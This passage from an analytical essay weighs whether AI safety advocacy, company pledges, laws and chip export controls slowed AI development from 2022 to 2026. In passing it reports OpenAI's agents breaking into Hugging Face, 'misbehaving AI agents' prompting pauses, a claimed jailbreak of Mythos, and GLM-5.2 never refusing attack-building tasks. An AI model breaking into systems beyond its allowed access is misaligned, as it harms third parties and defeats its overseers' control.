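| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | None | – |

### What the companies promised

The July 2023 commitments to the White House included testing models before release, which can delay a release but doesn't affect training. They applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Companies probably signed readily because the leading ones were already doing much of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had already tested GPT-4 at length.

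Five days after the first companies signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and for sharing good practice. The forum gave the leading developers a place to discuss safety, but it had no power over any company's training schedule.

The Seoul commitments were much stronger on paper, because they covered development as well as release. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. The clause also added little for the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already had similar terms in their own policies. If OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 resulted from such a promise, OpenAI's own 2023 policy is a more likely cause than the Seoul commitments. The clause could have mattered more for the other 13 signatories, but they were behind the frontier in May 2024, so a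 pause by one of them would have delayed a follower rather than the frontier.

The most unusual promise is in OpenAI's charter, which says OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests this might apply when the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

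Amodei has estimated that "powerful AI" is only one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Someone who believed him, and who considered Anthropic careful and ahead, could argue that the condition had been met, but OpenAI kept competing. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, close enough to success and ahead of OpenAI. When the leaders are a few months apart, it can always say that it expects to succeed first.

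Even if OpenAI kept this promise, AI development wouldn't necessarily slow down. A rival that gained OpenAI's chips and researchers would probably speed up at first. But it would also lose its closest competitor, so it could pause for longer before anyone else caught up.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Companies that wanted to slow down together would face a legal problem, because American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks just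 like such an agreement, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

A court that used the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defense. In a case Felstead cites, an association of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers.

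The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies design it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, the risk is higher, but they have a decent defense. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest. The features that would keep companies to a pause, such as binding commitments and compliance checks, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that they had an agreement.

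A company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damages. Federal guidance would help only partly, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials don't. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a given threshold, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

Antitrust law probably wasn't what prevented a joint slowdown between 2022 and 2025. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation on safety. But nobody has shown that the leading companies were ready to sign an agreement and that their lawyers stopped them. Amodei didn't want one at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers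 much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By summer 2026, the companies were more interested in slowing down. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

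In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators that access. For the agreement among companies, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start.

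Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). As evidence, they cited the executives' public replies to Amodei. They also traced the alleged coordination to a statement signed by senior staff in July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

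A court may well decide that a few public statements don't amount to an agreement. But the speed of this lawsuit supports Felstead's point that companies have to worry about the cost of litigation even if they would eventually win. The lawsuit also gives companies another reason to pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that year.

### Laws and their thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. One threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, and another was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for a data center (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A data center of that size would reach the model threshold in about 12 days if it ran at its theoretical maximum.

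The executive order required developers to report training runs above a computing threshold, including runs they were planning, but it didn't let the government delay them. The threshold was also too high to cover the models of the day. Epoch AI estimates that even Gemini Ultra used only half that much computing. If the largest runs kept growing at their usual rate, they would have passed the threshold around the middle of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, so it probably covered finished models for little more than half a year.

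The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 is above it. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. The Commission can then restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would delay its release in Europe but wouldn't stop the developer from training the next one.

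Europeans were already getting some AI products late for other reasons. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its US launch, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy. Google continued training Gemini during the delay.

Compute thresholds also became a worse guide to capability just as the frontier sped up in 2024. They work well if developers improve models mainly through larger training runs, but the extra computation reasoning models use to answer a question doesn't count as training. A model just below the threshold could therefore outperform one above it. Caputo notes that the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but he expects regulators to rely on the compute threshold in practice because it is much easier to apply.

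California's SB 1047 came closest to slowing frontier AI by law. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down before they began training it, and couldn't have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Even Anthropic opposed the bill at first, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", according to the AI Now Institute. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

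SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires disclosure but does not ban releases. Transformer points out that passing even this fairly light transparency law took almost three years from the launch of ChatGPT. SB 53 applied from January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law could have delayed a model between 2022 and 2025 unless companies slowed down in anticipation, and there is no sign that they did.

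In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it didn't become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters warned that without the ban the US would lose the AI race to China.

### How much the rules could slow development

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that concrete safety demands would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Alexander supports such rules and uses the estimate to argue that they are cheap, but it also suggests that they could gain little time.

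He starts with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the biggest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test for abilities such as hacking critical infrastructure, and tell the government about worrying results. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a large company. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

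People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent, ten times higher. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he thinks advocates will ask for next.

Alexander estimates that the US had about ten times as much computing power as China. If the rules raised American companies' costs by 2 percent, they could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times. Alexander treats the tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage increases in compute are worth equal amounts of time, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

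This is a rough guess based partly on private conversations, and Alexander also considers the possibility that it is ten times too low. A 10 percent cost would mean a delay of 15 to 30 days. Many rules together could matter even if each one cost little. If ten rules each added 10 percent, the same budget would buy 2.6 times less compute, which would mean a delay of five to ten months.

The estimate also converts delay into money, which doesn't always work. If a law made a company wait two months for an auditor's approval before training, the company couldn't necessarily shorten the wait by paying more. None of the laws that Alexander considered required such a wait. He also leaves out a full pause, since most of its supporters want it to include China.

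Alexander isn't sure the rules would slow the US relative to China. For example, SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their unreleased weights, and better security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. These are good arguments for the laws, but they make it less likely that the laws bought time.

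### Whether earlier advocacy paid off in 2026

Advocates might reply that the agreements and laws prepared governments to act once AI became more obviously dangerous. The US government did act in June 2026. Early that month, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them, including its own noncitizen employees (Fortune, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

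The order kept two finished models off the market for 19 days, so it most resembles a release delay. It might also have slowed Anthropic's research if foreign staff couldn't use the company's best models, but probably by less than three weeks. A wider version would have had a much larger effect on releases, though it would not have stopped anyone from training. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the British radio station LBC that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

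Some evidence connects the government's action to earlier safety work. Anthropic had publicly warned in April about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had complained that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up with AI. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way. The government also had people who could test models. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute the day after it issued Executive Order 14110. The institute survived the order's revocation under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July 2026 it helped measure the hacking abilities of a leading Chinese model.

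But the order had more immediate causes. The Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to an Axios report cited in Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW links the order to failed negotiations over military and intelligence use of Claude, and in March the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government didn't publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities. Without the text, it is hard to tell how much each cause mattered.

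The dispute with Anthropic probably isn't the whole explanation, because the government soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as evidence that the "voluntary" testing program was really a licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalized the program's rules in early August but kept them secret. If the government takes 30 days to examine each model before release, and the company can't do its own testing during that time, every release will come a month later.

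A model this good at hacking would probably have alarmed national security officials even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety. Earlier advocacy may have helped them respond faster, because they already had testers and a rough idea of what to test for. That would be a benefit, but the visible result was a release delay of a few weeks.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

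The accord resembles what safety advocates had requested for years. The 2023 pause letter had called for independent audits, and Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators less than three weeks before the signing. But Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of alarming safety failures that summer, including OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Trump had rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Advocates may have supplied the idea of outside audits, which the incidents then made urgent.

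They had less success in slowing AI development. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Seventeen days earlier, the leaders of four of the six signatories had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

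## Chip export controls: the comparison between US and Chinese models

The chip controls became legally binding almost at once and restricted Chinese developers but not American ones, so they allow a comparison that the other efforts don't. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The controls probably account for part of that gap, but the evidence can't show how much. There is no sign that any American developer used the lead over China to slow down before 2026.

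### How the controls work and how they changed

The US restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US also restricts sales of the machines used to make such chips, so that China can't easily produce its own.

The limits on chipmaking machines came first. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the US began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography tools from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only one company, which is Dutch, makes these tools, which print the finest circuits and cost over $100 million each. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first tool in 2019.

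The October 2022 rules extended export controls to AI chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others, which matters because developers wire thousands of them together. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, and Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) lists it among the blocked chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly, and legally sold them to China for about a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so slower data exchange no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but plenty of memory, making it poor for training large models but good for running them.

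| Date | What changed | Best Nvidia chip China could legally import |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Slow data exchange no longer exempts a chip | H20 |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell the H20 | Weaker chips |
| July 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | US reviews H200 applications one by one | H200, for approved buyers |

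The last change came in December 2025, when President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved sales to ten Chinese companies and charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the US.

By then the Chinese government was the one holding the chips back. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s arrived in August 2026 under Chinese import licenses, and each company had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s, three times as many chips as the world's largest AI cluster contained in March 2025, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved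 large-scale imports. Nvidia then told investors, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume.

The US also closed a large gap in its rules that month. Chinese companies had been renting banned chips in other countries' data centers. Under a new rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold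 is roughly 760 H200s. The same rule formally removed most of a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Who designed the controls

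Some critics attribute the 2022 rules to people in AI safety. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, appears to have closely steered the rules. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for a lot of AI safety research, funded CSET.

CSET did have personal links to the White House. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, but left to run the research organization RAND about three months before the rules came out. Tarun Chhabra, also formerly of CSET, was still in charge of technology at the National Security Council. A week before the announcement, he explained the administration's technology strategy at an event whose transcript Brookings (2022) published.

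He was describing the strategy of his superior, Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, whom Ambrose (2022) calls an architect of the controls. Sullivan (2022) set out the aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, three weeks before the rules were issued. He said the US used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He talked about military modernization and rivals stealing American technology, and pointed out that sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in its weapons. He didn't mention AI escaping human control.

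CSET's alumni probably did shape the rules. They held the right jobs, and AI Frontiers links the focus on AI chips to officials' growing awareness that better models depended on more training compute, a subject CSET had studied closely. But Jacobin's argument rests largely on what these officials had previously written and said. That record shows they favored such controls, but not who drafted them or why the president agreed. Even by Jacobin's account, they wanted to hamper China's progress relative to America's. The government adopted the controls to widen the US lead, though some of these officials may also have privately hoped to gain time for safety research.

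A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to give any of it up. Companies could still have chosen to, but Anthropic, where Chhabra went on to work, later argued for a longer lead. In July 2026, it urged the government to tighten the controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models by comparing when each country's models reached the same score on its capabilities index. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American. Chinese models have matched their scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

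The gap between US and Chinese models seems to have grown in late 2025. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 points and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Over the next five months, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new models that scored about the same as Qwen3 or slightly less, while Google raised the American record to 154. The gap went from about 2 points to almost 9. Epoch found that the frontier has advanced by 15.5 points a year since April 2024, so 9 points is about seven months of progress. The timing is roughly what one would expect from a chip shortage, but a few strong American releases could have had the same effect. The July difference is also well within the margin of error, since Qwen3's 90 percent interval runs from 142 to 148.

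The US government's estimate is similar. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The center's method resembles Epoch's but uses a different scale, on which V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's, so on tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time.

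DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI's results differed because it used different tests. It chose its benchmarks in advance, and two of them use unpublished questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, and 32 percent to 71 percent on hacking challenges.

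Two months later another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to one Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, but its estimates fall inside the range Epoch found independently.

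Some measures make China look even closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. But these percentages don't translate into months. When the leading model scores 98 percent on a test, a rival can score only slightly lower and still have needed an extra half year to get there.

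### How short of chips Chinese developers were

Chinese companies had far fewer good chips than American ones. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. If these were all H20s, they had the combined computing speed of about 150,000 H100s, less than xAI alone had in one cluster by March 2025. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 of them in 2025.

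The shortage also shows in the size of training runs. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, almost 16 times as much. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the Chinese model was about two years behind in compute, although it was only months behind in capability. Moonshot used a fifth of GPT-4's compute to train a model that scored 19 points higher than GPT-4.

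Chinese developers say the shortage of chips is hurting them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that its problem was the export bans on advanced chips. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had to limit customers' access, presumably because it didn't have enough chips. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that the shortage could slow the adoption of AI in China.

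These statements are good evidence that the controls had some effect, because Liang was describing his own company's main obstacle and had already shown that he could make strong models. They don't show how many months he lost. AI Frontiers concludes that the controls badly slowed China's chipmaking and may have made it harder to run models for many users, but didn't seriously slow improvements in the models. It also cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, often in badly managed data centers belonging to state-owned firms. If so, the national total understates the shortage at DeepSeek, which might not have been able to use a telecom company's spare chips.

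### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect

The follower delay is the actual gap minus the gap that would have existed without the controls. If the actual gap is seven months, for example, the controls delayed Chinese developers by three months if they would have been four months behind anyway, and not at all if they would have been seven months behind. The delay is at most about the whole gap, unless a Chinese company would otherwise have taken the lead, in which case the controls delayed the frontier too. A Chinese lead isn't an absurd scenario. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, if it had had the Dutch machines. But the decision to withhold those machines came years before the 2022 rules.

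The natural baseline is the gap just before the controls of October 2022, but there is little evidence on its size. GLM-130B, released that August by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, outperformed the original GPT-3, from mid-2020, on many English tests. By that crude comparison, China was about two years behind, and it has since caught up by well over a year. The controls might still have slowed Chinese companies. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the rules and gave them all a reason to invest in language models, so without the controls they might have caught up further.

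The delay between chip sales and model releases also complicates the comparison. Being unable to buy a chip this year affects the cluster a company builds next year and the models it releases after that, and the chips it already owns keep working. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China until the rules of October 2023. R1 was therefore mostly evidence that the first version of the controls had been too weak, although many people took it as proof that the controls didn't work when it alarmed American investors in January 2025.

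Chinese companies also got chips the rules were supposed to deny them. AI Frontiers reports that, until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC, about ten times what Huawei was expected to produce in 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centers. Technopolis News is a minor outlet, and the article doesn't describe the signs. The article also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule on remote access could cost Nvidia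 $44 billion to $62 billion in sales the following year, which suggests that renting chips abroad had become common.

All of this means that the measured gap reflects leaky controls. Airtight ones might have caused a longer delay.

Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes analysts who don't think this fully explains the companies' progress. Anthropic, which has an obvious commercial interest in the claim, attributes its Chinese rivals' rapid gains to distillation. That explanation is consistent with Chinese developers staying within about a year of American ones even though American progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. A developer that copies the leader's models will tend to trail by a few months, however fast the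 leader advances and almost regardless of how many chips each has.

The gap between US and Chinese models has also become harder to interpret since China began rejecting American chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, some of the delay will be due to China's refusal of 600,000 H200s that the US had agreed to sell. One could still attribute that refusal to the controls, since repeated changes in US export policy give China more reason to avoid American chips.

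### Whether the controls made China more efficient

Opponents say the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to get more out of each chip and by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the Biden administration had already faced weeks of criticism when it announced the full rules, because news of the first restrictions on Nvidia and AMD had come out on 1 September. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years arguing that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

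Both points have some merit. Kimi K2 Thinking is a remarkable model for its training budget. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs across the seven ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

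The usual reply is that China would have developed its own chips and more efficient training methods anyway. It set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei introduced an AI training chip in 2019. Efficient training saves money even for companies with plenty of chips. OpenAI, which was under no export controls, trained gpt-oss, its open model of August 2025, with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the leading Chinese open models. A developer that uses chips efficiently can also do more with each additional chip, which is presumably why Liang kept asking for more.

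The reply on efficiency is mostly convincing. Scarcity probably made Chinese developers try harder, but the controls backfired only if that extra effort gained them more than the missing chips would have. Nobody has shown that it did, and Liang plainly didn't think so. The argument about domestic chips is stronger, because a guaranteed market helps Huawei more each year and the benefit could outlast the controls. So far the limits on chipmaking machines have kept Huawei's output low. If China overcomes those limits, the controls will have delayed its developers for some years and then left them with a supply of chips that the US can't restrict.

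More efficient methods developed in China can also speed up frontier AI in the US. DeepSeek publishes its methods and its models' weights, so American developers, who have many more chips, can adopt them.

### Whether anyone used the lead to slow down

A lead over China gives American developers time for safety only if they use it. With a seven-month lead, they could all pause development for about seven months before Chinese developers caught up, assuming the Chinese developers kept their usual pace.

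The pause could last longer if Chinese progress depends on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the US through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They argue that the important figure is what the gap would be if the US slowed down. If Chinese developers progressed at only half their usual pace without new American models to copy, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. But Chinese developers could still learn from models already public, so they might not slow down much until they had nearly caught up with those.

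Nobody used the seven-month lead over China to pause development between 2022 and 2025. The lead belonged to the American developers as a group, and they are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. If one company had paused alone, an American rival would have overtaken it before a Chinese one did. To use the lead, the companies would have had to agree to pause together, which competition law makes risky, or the government would have had to make them pause, which would have contradicted the purpose of the export controls.

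The pauses of 2026 are the first that might count as using the US lead over Chinese models to slow down. Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks, which used up about a fifth of an average lead. It had argued for longer leads in July and for a slower pace in September, and the two positions fit together because a longer lead makes a slowdown less dangerous. But the chip controls were in their fourth year by then, and the immediate reasons for the pauses were security and misbehaving AI agents. There is no public evidence that either Anthropic or OpenAI would have kept going if Chinese models had been closer behind.

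The controls may have made it harder to slow AI development. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes them as turning a trade war into "an all-out battle for technological supremacy", in which China retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Once the US government had declared that it needed the largest possible lead, anyone proposing a pause had to explain why the US should let China catch up. Senators raised the worry about China catching up in response to the 2023 letter, and supporters of a ban on state AI laws raised it again in 2025.

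The controls probably hardened a rivalry that already existed. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American companies were racing mainly against each other, and ChatGPT would have set them off without the controls too. Even opponents of the controls talked about winning. Huang, for instance, argued that selling chips would keep the world dependent on American technology. Four years on, the two countries are still racing while both express concern about the risks, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

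The export controls may also have helped American developers go slightly faster. In 2023 OpenAI couldn't get enough chips, and every chip Nvidia didn't sell to China was available to somebody else. In November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief, Colette Kress, similarly said she expected no loss of overall revenue from the new rule on remote access, because other customers were already waiting.

Delaying the followers gave defenders time to prepare, even if the leading developers did not slow down. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so once a Chinese developer matches a dangerous ability, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it never refused. But on the full version of that test, it captured only 21 percent of the available goals, against 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which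 Anthropic had announced two months earlier and shared with selected defenders. Those defenders had those two months, and some months more, to fix their software before an equally capable model became free to download. The chip controls account for part of that time, in proportion to how much of the gap they caused.

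## Testimony that safety efforts sped AI up

Some critics argue that people worried about AI sped it up by founding leading AI companies, developing a method that made chatbots useful, and convincing investors and governments that the technology was enormously powerful. The best-supported parts of this case mostly concern events before 2022, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the pause letter, the company promises or the laws. Estimates of the speed-up range from a few days to a few years, and all are guesses.

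### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

Worry about AI helped create several of the companies now building it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who had come to distrust Altman founded Anthropic.

The future founders of Anthropic had already done a lot to speed AI up while they were at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would leave time to make them safe before less careful rivals caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up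 more gradually. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had intended, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, but its leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Their refusal is decent evidence that OpenAI mattered, but Google already had the money and the technology in 2020, as well as senior researchers who wanted to scale it. Without OpenAI, a delay of several years would have required Google's leaders to keep refusing while smaller models improved.

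Nearly all of this happened before October 2022. For the later period, critics mainly complain that Anthropic's presence made OpenAI hurry. Anthropic did behave like a competitor. Its investor pitch, which leaked in April 2023, described spending a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round because he was concerned about AI, later replied to this kind of criticism by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start otherwise. He is probably right about the money, although as a shareholder he has an interest in reaching that conclusion. He also admitted that it is often unclear whether such an investment does more good than harm.

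### The guess of three to five months

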